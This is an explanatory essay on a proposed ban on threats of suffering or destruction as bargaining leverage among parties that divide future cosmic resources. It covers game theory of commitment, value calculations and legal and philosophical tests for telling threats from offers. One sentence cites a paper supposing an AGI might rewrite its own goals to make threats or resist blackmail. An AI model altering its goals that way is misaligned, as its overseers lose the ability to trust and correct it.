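# Banning the threat of suffering or destruction as a bargaining tool in a shared future

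## How suffering in one territory can be used as leverage over another

A ban on threats of suffering or destruction is a rule that parties with different values could adopt when they divide resources among themselves. It would forbid any party to win concessions by threatening to create something another party finds terrible, or to destroy something another party prizes, even if the threatener would act only inside its own territory. The idea appears in writing about the very long-term future, in which the resources may be whole galaxies and the parties may be nations, movements or kinds of mind that do not exist yet. The underlying problem of when making a threat is worthwhile, and why anyone should believe one, is older and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

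*Disvalue* here means whatever is bad by a given party's values. For many people that is suffering, but for others it might be the loss of a species, a holy place or a work of art.

### Who does well out of a division

People who disagree about what makes a future good can divide territory instead of trying to convert or defeat one another. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go well, gives the example of a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a small group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both groups get a future close to the best they can imagine. Forethought mostly envisions this bargaining happening before anyone settles distant space, when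 the parties would be trading claims to places nobody has reached.

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* gives rough numbers for a similar split. Values centred on ordinary human life near Earth would be about 99% satisfied with 1% of the cosmos, and values whose satisfaction grows in proportion to resources would be 99% satisfied with the rest. Trade, negotiation or even war could produce this result, since each side would bargain or fight hardest for what it wants most. The essay puts the chance of such a future at about 5%.

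These sums include what each side receives but not what each side thinks about the other's share. For some people, that omission is harmless. If I care only about my own territory, a fair portion and a secure border give me everything I could want from the deal, and what happens across the border doesn't matter to me.

Someone with *universe-wide values* is in a different position. These are values concerned with what happens everywhere, including in other parties' territory. A person who thinks suffering is bad usually thinks it is bad wherever it occurs, and a division of the galaxies gives such a person control over only some of the places where it might occur. (The phrase has a narrower use too. In *Implications of ECL*, a draft essay about cooperation between civilisations that can never meet, it covers only values for which effects beyond the region our actions can reach would outweigh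 everything else, if one could have large enough effects there. Caring about the galaxy next door is enough for the sense used here.)

Caring about distant places also has large advantages, which is one reason not to treat it only as a weakness. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of some good that they all want to exist, wherever it is. Acting alone, each fills their galaxy with copies. If they all agree to produce the common good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. They gain only because they care what happens in galaxies they do not own.

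The same essay cautions that a group able to act together on what its members all want may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off on balance by its own values. It is less sure about people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, because they would face the risk with less of the benefit.

### Alice, Bob and the animals

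The 2025 essay contains the simplest case of the problem. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice does not care about it at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he does not value. Forethought observes that Bob will probably think the world worse than it would have been without Alice, whether he hands over the resources or she carries out the threat.

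Alice need not be cruel to make this threat. Her indifference to the suffering makes the threat easy to carry out, since doing so goes against nothing she cares about. She also never touches anything that belongs to Bob, which separates this case from ordinary extortion. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, gives a more familiar example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. A good enough safe would protect Bob's money, but it couldn't protect animals he cares about in Alice's territory. Secure borders, which make dividing resources attractive in the first place, also protect Alice's freedom to do what she threatens.

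Alice could also threaten to destroy something that Bob prizes, or to stop producing something he values. A footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats these threats as less worrying, because using a given amount of resources to cause a specific harm usually does more damage than using it to remove a good. That seems generally right, though it would not hold for a party whose values centre on a few irreplaceable things.

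The table shows the value of each outcome to each party, relative to the situation in which Alice makes no threat (zero).

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob concedes | 10 | −10 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, and Alice carries the threat out | −1 | −100 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, and Alice drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

The 10 stands for the resources that would change hands. The 1 is what Alice gives up by putting some of her own resources into something she has no use for, and the 100 is how bad the result would be by Bob's values. Each column has its own scale, so the table doesn't imply that Bob's loss is a hundred times Alice's. The argument needs only comparisons within a column.

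Alice moves first, Bob answers, and Alice moves last. We can solve this game by starting from the end, because a sensible player chooses each move by considering what will follow. If Bob has refused, Alice can no longer gain 10. She ends at −1 if she carries out the threat and at 0 if she drops it, so she drops it. Bob can predict this, so he expects to end at 0 if he refuses and at −10 if he concedes, and he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she sees that threatening will gain her nothing.

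Bob would much rather lose 10 than 100, but he does not face that choice as long as Alice would rather not lose 1 to carry out her threat after he refuses.

### What makes a threat believable

Now suppose that, before Bob answers, Alice can arrange for a refusal to lead to the harm whether or not she still wants it at that point. The last row of the table no longer applies, so Bob must choose between −10 and −100, and he concedes. Alice finishes with 10 and never loses the 1, so she does better by giving up one of her own options. A step like this, which binds one's later action in a way that others can check, is called a *commitment*.

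The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the point that a threat announces an act the threatener would prefer not to perform when the time comes. Its force therefore depends on his ability to commit himself in advance. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, describes a similar game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the answer or punishes. Ellsberg argued that threats are usually somewhat implausible, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off, and that the threatener's problem is to make the victim believe them anyway.

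Ellsberg listed four ways this happens. A threatener may bind himself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He may leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener. Or he may appear irrational or actually be irrational. Only the irrevocable step and the forfeit are commitments in the sense above. The other two work by creating doubt, so a rule that banned only formal commitments would miss them.

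A threat can work even if its target doubts it will be carried out. In the example, if Bob puts the chance that Alice would act at *p*, his expected loss is 100*p* if he refuses and 10 if he concedes, so on average he does better to concede whenever *p* is above one in ten. This assumes that Bob will never have another such encounter. As Baumann notes, conceding also shows other people that Bob gives in, so his true loss may be well above the amount demanded. If it were 30, he should concede only when *p* is above three in ten.

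The $10,000 version of the story has the same one-in-ten threshold, because Alice demands a tenth of what she could destroy. In that version, the harm can never exceed what Bob owns. But if Bob cares about what happens anywhere in the universe, the harm Alice can threaten is limited by what she could do with her own territory, not by the size of his.

Bob may also be able to commit himself to refusing, and it is unclear who would come out ahead. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents who can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. Alice might foresee a refusal and make no threat. Baumann thinks it just as plausible at first sight that Alice would commit herself in a way Bob could verify, and that Bob, foreseeing the harm, would give in. He finds no obvious solution even in this case.

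Perfect prediction should at least prevent an *executed threat*, which is a threat that the target refuses and the threatener then carries out. Baumann explains why in *Research priorities for preventing threats*. A threatener who foresees a concession has nothing to carry out, and one who foresees a refusal has no reason to threaten. But real parties predict badly. If Alice commits to a threat because she believes Bob will concede, and Bob has committed never to concede, the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both.

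Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts ironclad, and sees this as a benefit because mistrust blocks many useful bargains today. But the same technology would presumably make threats more credible too, since a device that lets Alice prove she will keep a promise would also let her prove she will carry out a threat, unless the device or the law treats the two differently.

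### The proposed ban

Under the proposal, all parties would renounce such threats, most naturally as a condition of receiving their share. A threat here is a conditional commitment to make another party worse off than some baseline outcome unless that party concedes something. In the example, the ban would keep Alice and Bob on the first row. It would have to be universal, or close to it, because a single powerful party outside it could still use its territory against everyone who cares what happens there.

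A ban on such threats is narrower than a ban on the harmful acts themselves. If Alice mistreated animals for profit, with no thought of Bob, she would not be threatening him, and he could still pay her to stop. Parties that could agree on which acts to prohibit everywhere would hardly need a separate rule about threats. The narrower rule is attractive because it doesn't require Alice to share Bob's concern for animals. She gives up one way of bargaining but can still run her territory as she likes.

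In this game, a ban could also forbid Alice to make the threat, prevent the commitment that makes it believable, or block the payment that makes it worthwhile. Baumann raises the last two as open questions in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, asking how one could prevent commitments to carry out threats and whether one could check that an agent is not being extorted before allowing it to transfer resources. In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, he separates measures that change how targets react from measures that make threateners less willing or able to threaten. A ban falls mainly in the second group, and he argues that, at least at first sight, there is reason to think the two groups are comparably important.

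No worked-out treaty text for such a ban seems to exist, and the idea has no single recognised author. Baumann comes closest. He suggests that extortion may be rare today mainly because it is illegal, and he asks how effective punishment could deter future agents in radically different circumstances, and how well today's extortion laws would work for this. He lists these as research questions and does not draft an answer. He does expect some support for a ban, because extortion destroys more than it creates, so anyone unsure whether they will make or receive threats has an interest in making threats harder. This reason doesn't apply to Alice in the example, who has no universe-wide values, so nobody can use this kind of leverage against her.

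Forethought writes that it is "not obvious" that a legal system which reliably prevented threats of this kind would be stable and agreeable to all parties, and it concludes that the danger can arise even where law governs relations between the different views. Existing legal systems punish extortion and blackmail, often treat the threat of a crime as a crime, and may decline to enforce a contract signed under duress. Yet Forethought points out that they have not drawn the line in a way that excludes value-destroying threats, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

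That evidence seems suggestive at best. Legislators have never had to deal with parties who own galaxies and care about what happens in each other's, so the gap may show only that nobody has needed to fill it. On the other hand, much of the present law on threats relies on a list of acts that are already crimes, and in a divided future each territory might write its own list. The law would then not cover a threat to do something lawful in the threatener's own territory, which is the kind of threat Alice makes.

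Forethought also says that it has not looked into the issue in depth, so its doubt is better read as a first impression than as a finding. It points to only two discussions, a 2019 preface by Jesse Clifton to a research agenda on cooperation and conflict, and a 2018 essay by Baumann on ways to deflect threats onto harmless targets. It says there are so few because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely, which makes people reluctant to circulate their work. If so, the lack of a published draft is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to write one, and any objections to such an attempt would be just as hard to find.

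## How much value threats could destroy, and who would sign a ban

A ban on threats would take effort to negotiate, so it matters how much harm threats could do without one. Most threats would probably do no harm, because the target would concede or the threatener would back down. But on many moral views, carrying out a few would be enough to spoil an otherwise excellent future.

Forethought makes this point with a short calculation in a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose that parties spend a share *t* of all resources on executed threats, each of which produces the worst thing those resources could produce. Everything else goes to the best possible use. If bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best one available, is

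(1 − *t*) − *wt*

With *t* at 1% and *w* at 1, the result is 0.98. The loss is two percentage points because the 1% stops producing good things and starts producing bad ones. With *w* at 100, the result is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than a future with nothing of value. The result is negative when *t* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is half of all resources when *w* is 1, about 9% when *w* is 10 and just under 1% when *w* is 100.

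The weight *w* combines a moral judgement with a fact about the world. It is higher if a person thinks an hour of agony is worse than an hour of joy is good, and higher if a given amount of energy and matter can produce more suffering than joy. Nobody has a good estimate of how those two amounts will compare in the distant future. The weight also varies with the threat and with who is judging it.

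The calculation assumes that all the other resources go to the best possible use, which is generous. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill, who co-wrote the longer essay, guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of the value it could. If the remaining resources yield only a tenth of what they could, spending 1% on worst-case threats makes the total negative once *w* is about 10, rather than about 100.

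### Which moral views are most exposed

The formula treats value as *unbounded*, so twice as many good lives are always twice as good. On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling, and a civilisation could come close to it with a small part of the available resources. *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, distinguishes two kinds of bounded view. *Joint* views subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to the result. *Separate* views apply one limit to the goods, and perhaps another to the bads, before adding the two together.

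The essay compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose a unit is what one star system can produce, *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), and *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*). One unit of good then has half the maximum possible value. The future without any bad scores 5/6, or 0.83, whether we sum goods and bads jointly or separately. The mixed future scores 9/10 if we sum jointly, which is better, but 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, if we sum separately, which is much worse.

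The gap is much larger at a larger scale. Our descendants could reach about 10²² stars. If they used all but one well, and that one as badly as possible, the whole future would have just under half of the achievable value on a view that sums goods and bads separately. The table applies the same method to a future in which 1% of resources go to worst-case executed threats and the rest to the best possible use. A score of 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a future with nothing of value.

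| Kind of view | Bads weigh the same as goods | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Bounded above and below, summed jointly | Almost 1 | Almost −1 |
| Bounded above and below, summed separately | About 0 | About 0 |
| Bounded above only, summed separately | Far below 0 | Further below 0 |

On jointly summed views, a tiny change in the balance of good and bad can turn a near-perfect future into a terrible one. With *w* at 100, a future that spends 0.98% of its resources on executed threats scores almost 1, and one that spends 1% scores almost −1. Forethought regards this kind of jump as a reason to doubt such views, and finds separate summing more natural. It also doubts that there is a limit to how bad a future can be, because someone who believed in one could accept any amount of extra suffering in an already terrible world for the sake of a small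 good. That leaves the last row of the table as perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view, and threats do the most damage on that row.

These differences also affect how effective a ban would have to be. Suppose a ban cut the share used to carry out threats from 1% to 0.01%. On the unbounded view, it would recover 99% of the loss. On the view in the third row, it would achieve almost nothing, because 10¹⁸ star systems full of suffering are as close to the floor as 10²⁰. On the view in the last row, it would prevent an immense amount of harm but still leave a future far worse than nothing.

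Forethought concludes that if threats could be prevented, trade would lead to a mostly great future on all but the unbounded views. That seems too hopeful for anyone who adds up goods and bads separately. If what happens in one star system out of 10²² is enough to halve the value of the future, then a single star system where someone mistreats animals for profit could do so too, and a ban on threats would not prevent that. The case for a ban looks strongest for people who weigh bads heavily and think that reducing them by 99% is about 99% as good as eliminating them.

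People who are unsure which view is right still have reason to worry. *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with three views that all rate the best achievable future at 1 and extinction at 0. Two of them rate the worst achievable future at −1, and the third, which sets no lower limit on value, rates it at −10,000. Someone who gives the three equal weight gets an average of −3,334, so a chance of the worst future of about one in 3,300 would cancel out an otherwise certain best future. The essay cautions that this way of averaging is arbitrary and that other ways of comparing the views give quite different answers. Forethought draws a more modest practical conclusion, that most of the views it considers are sensitive to executed threats, so it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats even at some sacrifice.

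### What threats cost when nobody carries them out

The formula counts only executed threats. If every target conceded, *t* would be zero and the formula would give a perfect score, because it assumes that everyone spends the remaining resources well. But the resources a target hands over may be wasted by the target's values.

Suppose people who share Bob's values hold 20% of all resources, and what everyone else does with theirs is neither good nor bad by those values. If Bob's group gives up half its resources in response to threats, it loses half the value it could have achieved, even though nobody has harmed any animals. Forethought suspects that people with the best moral views will be less willing than others to make threats, so extortion would tend to move resources away from them. A high *w* makes this loss worse. Someone who thinks bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, and who considers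 only a single encounter, would give up as much as 10% of all resources to prevent the worst use of 0.1%.

Threats could also change what people care about. MacAskill notes that groups might modify themselves so that they can make threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as broadly capable as a person, might rewrite its own goals for strategic reasons, including to make threats and to resist blackmail. A party could likewise escape threats by ceasing to care about what happens beyond its borders, which would be a loss. A ban could let people keep caring about distant suffering without being threatened because of it.

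### Who gains by signing

How much a party benefits from a ban depends on whether it is exposed, meaning that it has universe-wide values that others could use against it. In the example of Alice, Bob and the animals, a successful threat moved 10 from Bob to Alice, while one that was carried out lost Alice 1 and Bob 100. Suppose 95% of threats succeed and 5% are carried out. On average, the threatener then gains 9.45 and the target loses 14.5. The next table shows what each of them can expect from a single round of threats.

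| Who is exposed | Without a ban | Gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | −5.05 each | 5.05 each |
| Bob only | Alice 9.45, Bob −14.5 | Alice −9.45, Bob 14.5 |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |

When two parties are both exposed to each other's threats, the concessions they extract cancel out and only the damage from threats that are carried out remains, so both should be glad to sign a ban. When neither is exposed, a ban between them does nothing, and they might refuse to sign if it came with even a small burden, such as inspections.

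The middle row is the difficult case because Alice would be giving up a valuable option in exchange for protection she doesn't need. She would sign for any payment above 9.45, and Bob would pay up to 14.5, so a deal is possible. The gap of 5.05 comes entirely from executed threats. If threats were never carried out, the gap would close, and Bob would be paying 10 for a ban to avoid conceding 10. So a ban that Bob has to buy at the full price protects the animals but saves him few resources.

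Alice may sign for less than this if her wants are modest. Someone who mainly wants a good life near home might sign in return for a slightly better position there. But if Alice always wants more galaxies, Bob can only get her to sign by giving her resources he was hoping to protect.

Alice is also an extreme case. Many people care about something outside their own territory, even if only a shrine or distant relatives, and in a world with many parties someone else might be able to threaten it. Forethought's doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented threats is most persuasive when applied to powerful parties who care about very little.

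### Whether asking for payment is itself a threat

Suppose Alice won't sign the ban unless Bob pays her. Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline, which here is what would have happened if she had never approached him. If Bob refuses and she goes home and never bothers him again, he is no worse off than if she had stayed away, so she made an offer, though perhaps a greedy one. But if she will go on threatening the animals when he refuses, he ends up worse off than if she had stayed away, so demanding payment for her signature is a way of making her original threat.

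Alice could use the same words in both cases. If Bob were certain that she would never threaten him, he would pay nothing for her signature, so any price she can charge for the signature alone comes from the possibility of a threat. She might still fairly ask him to cover the cost of inspections. But a negotiator who agrees to pay for signatures should expect some parties to make themselves look as dangerous as they can.

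If the ban takes effect only once everyone signs, Alice's refusal also leaves Bob exposed to threats from a third party, Carol, who would have signed. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, even if she threatens nobody, so she can demand more in return for signing. A ban that bound each signatory once a reasonable number had joined would give her less bargaining power, but it would leave her free to make threats if she didn't sign.

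Similar questions arise if the others refuse to trade with Alice, or to recognise her claim to any territory, until she signs. Refusing to trade leaves her about where she would have been without them. Denying her territory she would otherwise have had is harder to defend, unless nobody had a claim to it before the parties agreed on a division.

### Signing before the parties know what they will value

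Alice holds out because she knows she is not exposed. Forethought observes that none of us know what we would value after long reflection, so we are all to some extent behind a *veil of ignorance*, meaning that we must choose rules without knowing what position we will occupy. Great wealth may also change what people want. Once people have satisfied the wants that take only modest resources, more of them may turn to goals that can use whole galaxies, and some of those goals will concern what happens everywhere.

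Suppose two parties know that only one of them will turn out to be exposed, but not which. On the figures above, each does better with a ban, even without payment, if its own chance of being the exposed one is above about 39%. Both would therefore sign without payment if each party's chance is between about 39% and 61%. A party that puts its chance at only 20% would want about 4.7 to sign, half of what it would demand if it were sure of being safe.

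Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a more general argument for deals made before an intelligence explosion, in which AI would speed up its own development and perhaps give one country or company lasting dominance. In its main example, two great powers compete for 10,000 units of resources. The winner takes nearly everything and the loser is left with 1 unit. Each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of competing. An equal split gives them 5,000 each, and both prefer it until one side's chance of winning passes about 92%.

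The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the minimum it would accept. It is 9,800 at even odds, about 6,000 when one side has a 90% chance and about 900 at 99%. Waiting shrinks it on average, whatever the current odds. If the odds are 90% today and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move them to 80% or 100%, the surplus will average about 4,200 tomorrow, compared with 6,000 today. If the division of the surplus is fixed, the weaker side wants to settle early and the stronger side has a reason to wait. But because waiting shrinks the expected surplus, the weaker side can offer the stronger one enough to settle now.

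This applies only partly to a ban. The surplus in the great-power case exists because both sides dislike risk. In the example of Alice and Bob, the total gain from a ban is 5.05 whoever turns out to be exposed, so delay doesn't reduce it. Delay does remove the chance that both will sign without compensation. If the parties also dread being the exposed one, which seems likely given what they could lose, delay harms them more.

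Forethought links its argument to two older ones about choosing behind a veil. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who maximise their expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would choose the one whose worst position is least bad. Rawls's view favours a ban, which raises the worst position from −14.5 to 0. Harsanyi's supports a ban only if we can compare Bob's losses with Alice's gains on one scale, and critics have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense.

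A more practical difficulty is that the veil hides little, since Bob already cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Forethought expects that many people will not want open-ended reflection on their values, and compares them to politicians who choose advisers who already agree with them. A party like that treats its present values as final, so if those values leave it unexposed to threats, it will refuse to sign now just as it would later. It may also be one of the parties whose signature matters most.

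Another objection to early deals is that people would be making enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Signing a ban on threats is less risky in this way, because people keep all their resources and give up only one way of using them. The greater danger is that people who sign before they understand what bargaining between galaxies will be like might word the ban badly, outlawing legitimate pressure or leaving out a kind of threat that nobody had thought of.

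One remedy is to make early agreements temporary, but this suits a ban on threats badly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends temporary terms for major new laws and institutions, citing Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. It also cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements that made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. By the time a ban on threats came up for renewal, however, the parties may know who is exposed, and Alice would be in the same position as if they had never signed early. A clause that releases anyone who made an honest mistake has a similar weakness, since the people most eager to use it would be those who had discovered that they were safe.

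The parties might do better to make the prohibition permanent and review only the definition of a threat, keeping the old definition in force until they agree on a new one. Anyone who profits from a gap in the old definition could still block its repair. The parties would also do well to settle the ban and the division of territory together. If they divided the territory first, Alice would already have her share, and Bob would have nothing left to offer for her signature.

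## Telling a threat from an offer

A permanent ban would need to define a threat from the day the parties signed it. Almost everything in that definition depends on the baseline, which in the earlier examples was what would have happened if the proposer had never approached the target. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested several other baselines, which give conflicting answers even in ordinary cases such as the six below.

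- Bob's neighbour plays loud music every evening because he loves it. He says he will stop for $10.
- Another neighbour doesn't care for music. He has started playing it loudly so that Bob will pay him $10 to stop.
- Alice has sent Bob free warnings of dangerous solar storms for years, at almost no cost to herself. She says she will stop unless he pays.
- Alice owns an ancient temple that Bob reveres. She has no other plans for the site, but she says she will demolish it unless he pays.
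- Bob tells Alice that he will destroy any fleet she sends to raid his territory.
- Carol has stopped buying Alice's goods, and says she will start again when Alice treats her animals better.

A ban should cover the neighbour who plays for payment and the demolition of the temple, but not the music lover, Bob's defences or Carol's boycott. The storm warnings are harder to classify. Forethought notes that people today have far less legal recourse against threats to withhold a good than against threats to cause a harm. Ordinary trade also depends on people being free to stop supplying things, so the ban should probably not cover threats to withhold benefits.

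### What would have happened otherwise

*Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes how two philosophers disagreed about the baseline for telling a threat from an offer. Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making a worse offer, not a threat.

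A more serious problem with using the normal course of events as the baseline for a ban is that a patient party can change what is normal. If the second neighbour plays his music for a year before he mentions money, noise becomes normal and his demand starts to look like an offer. Alice could likewise mistreat animals for a decade before naming a price for stopping.

Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's own contribution. The merchant then counts as making an offer, since his customers are no worse off than they would be without his shop. But if we subtract the music lover altogether, he counts as making a threat, because Bob would have a quiet evening if the house next door were empty.

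Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) treats this kind of case better. Suppose your neighbour wants to put up an ugly structure on his land. Nozick regards paying him to drop the plan as a *productive* exchange, even though you might be better off if he didn't exist. If the neighbour doesn't want the structure and planned it only to sell you his promise not to build, the exchange is unproductive, because you are paying for relief from something you would never have faced if nobody could sell such relief. Nozick also counts buying a blackmailer's silence and paying a protection racket as unproductive.

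This suggests a more exact baseline, which is what the proposer would have done if no payment had been possible. It correctly separates the two musical neighbours, but it makes whether a proposal is a threat depend on the proposer's motive, which is hard to observe.

### What the target is owed

Other philosophers use a moral baseline. They count a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the target with less than others owe them. Alan Wertheimer defended a version of this view in 1987. He accepted that different baselines suit different questions, but the moral one seems necessary for judging when coercion is wrong.

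The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* (2023) describes a difficulty with using moral duties to tell threats from offers. On that test, a passer-by who demands a fortune for an easy and safe rescue of a drowning stranger isn't threatening her if nobody has a duty to rescue her. Whether he is threatening her therefore depends on whether that duty exists, which people dispute.

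This difficulty would be worse for parties that divide territory, because they would be doing so over moral disagreements. If they agree to owe each other only respect for borders, none of the six cases counts as a threat. The temple belongs to Alice, the speakers belong to the neighbour, and nobody owes Bob free storm warnings. Alice's threat to mistreat the animals in her own territory would not count as one either. Giving Bob a claim against her on the animals' behalf would fix this, but Alice would then have accepted a rule about how to treat animals, and the ban was meant to avoid such rules.

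A footnote in *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions that some defenders of a moral baseline would include overall benefit as well as rights. That doesn't help much here, since Alice gives the animals no weight when she judges what is beneficial.

The moral baseline is still the best of these for Bob's warning, which isn't a threat because nobody owes a raider an undefended target. A ban could use the moral baseline for this narrower purpose, because the parties would at least agree about borders.

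### Whether it pays to be known to refuse

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks why the baseline of not being blackmailed should matter, since that outcome is no longer available when the target decides how to respond. One commenter answers by considering what the target would have wanted beforehand, which is for a trader to choose them but for a threatener to choose someone else.

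One possible test is to call a demand a threat if the target would have done better had the proposer known from the start that the target would refuse. Suppose the noise bothers Bob as much as losing $30 would. Once either neighbour has named his price, Bob must choose between losing $10 and losing $30. If the music lover had known that Bob would never pay, he would have played his music anyway, and Bob would have lost $30. The second neighbour would have left the speakers in the shop, so Bob would have lost nothing, which makes this neighbour's demand a threat.

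We have to apply the test to refusing every deal, not only the one proposed. Suppose Carol would sell her house for as little as 100 but asks for 150. Her price is not a threat, yet a buyer she knew would refuse anything above 101 would do better than one who might pay 150. A buyer she knew would refuse any price would simply not get the house.

Even with this correction, the test covers too much. Alice's storm warnings cost her almost nothing, so she would probably keep sending them even if she were sure that Bob would never pay. By this test, her demand is a threat. So is Carol's boycott, if she would go back to buying Alice's goods once she saw that it was hopeless. Worse, the test makes Bob the threatener if his defences are expensive and he would build them only because he expects them to deter Alice. If he were certain that she would ignore his warning, he would save his money and she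 could raid him easily, so she does better if he knows she will refuse to be deterred. A ban that relied on this test alone would treat people who defend themselves as offenders.

The test can also miss some threats. Nozick points out that the neighbour may ask several people in the street to pay him not to play music. If only Bob is sure to refuse, the neighbour will still play in the hope that Carol pays. Bob then gains nothing from his reputation, so the demand counts as an offer under the test. In a future where many parties cared about animals, most threats against animals would have several targets who might concede. The question should therefore be what the proposer would have done if nobody could be expected to concede.

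The table shows which cases count as threats under each test. It assumes that the second neighbour has only just begun to play, that the parties owe each other nothing beyond respect for property and borders, and that Bob's defences and Carol's boycott are meant only to influence Alice.

| Case | Usual course of events | Without the proposer | What the target is owed | Known refusal | Should a ban cover it? |
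|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music for pleasure | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Music for payment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Storm warnings withheld | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Temple demolished | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defensive warning | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Boycott | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the tests matches the last column. The known-refusal test comes close if we add exceptions for withheld benefits and for defence, but we can't derive those exceptions from the test itself.

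### Why blackmail is a crime

Lawyers have long argued about a similar problem, blackmail. I may reveal an embarrassing truth about you, and I may ask you for money, but if I ask for money in return for keeping quiet, I commit a crime. Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, conclude that the law is mistaken, because if a person may lawfully do something, he may lawfully threaten to do it. They would still punish threats of violence against people or their property. On their principle, Alice could demand money for not destroying her own temple.

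English judges disagreed about this principle after a 1926 case that Block and McGee recount. An official of a motor-trade association offered to leave a garage off the association's list of boycotted dealers for £250. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected the defence that the association had a lawful right to list the garage. Lord Justice Scrutton could not understand why. He imagined a landowner who plans to build a house that will spoil a neighbour's view. The neighbour begs him not to build and pays the £1,000 he asks for. Scrutton thought it absurd that the neighbour could later recover the money as obtained by threats. He didn't say whether the landowner wanted the house, which is what matters on Nozick's account.

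Block and McGee were answering an economic explanation of the crime of blackmail by Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman. If a blackmailer spends $200 finding out a secret that his victim will pay $300 to keep hidden, he has used up $200 of real resources uncovering information only to conceal it again. Ginsburg and Shechtman would therefore outlaw threats that consume resources and produce nothing except the enjoyment of spite or a reputation for carrying out threats. They would permit a threat to do something lawful that brings the threatener a material benefit, and would let a valuable employee threaten to resign unless her pay goes up. This rule seems to give the right answer about the temple, since demolition would use up labour and leave Alice with an empty site she doesn't want.

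Block and McGee object that some secrets come to light by accident, without anyone spending resources to find them, which is a fair point against the argument from waste. Their main objection concerns the word "benefit". Ginsburg and Shechtman concede that if a man enjoys building a fence to spite his neighbour, economic theory gives no reason to disregard his enjoyment. But people presumably do things because they expect some satisfaction. If enjoyment counts as a benefit, hardly any threat would fail the test, and if it doesn't, the music lover fails along with the blackmailer.

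The legal scholar James Lindgren's explanation doesn't depend on waste. He argues that a blackmailer bargains with a chip that belongs to someone else, such as the adulterer's spouse. This fits the animals fairly well, since Alice uses their suffering to get something for herself, but it doesn't fit the temple, which she owns. The argument also requires her to accept that animals have claims of their own. In *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), Hardin objects that Lindgren assumes the chip matters morally without deriving this from any moral theory.

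Hardin thinks we can't find the wrong in blackmail by studying a single case, because some blackmail has the same strategic structure as ordinary exchange. We should instead compare how whole systems of rules would work. It may be sensible to outlaw a class of deals that includes some harmless ones, if errors in sorting them from the harmful ones would do more damage than banning them all. That is probably the right way to judge a ban on threats too, so a definition of a threat can be worth having even if it gets some cases wrong.

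Nozick's position is useful to supporters of a ban because it doesn't require them to show that Alice violates anyone's rights. Wysocki's *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* cites Eric Mack's observation that Nozick has two separate grounds for prohibiting an act, that it violates rights and that abstaining from it is unproductive. Critics regard this as a flaw in a theory that is supposed to rest on rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* trace it to his wording, which refers to acts that "might harm" others where one would expect acts that might violate their rights.

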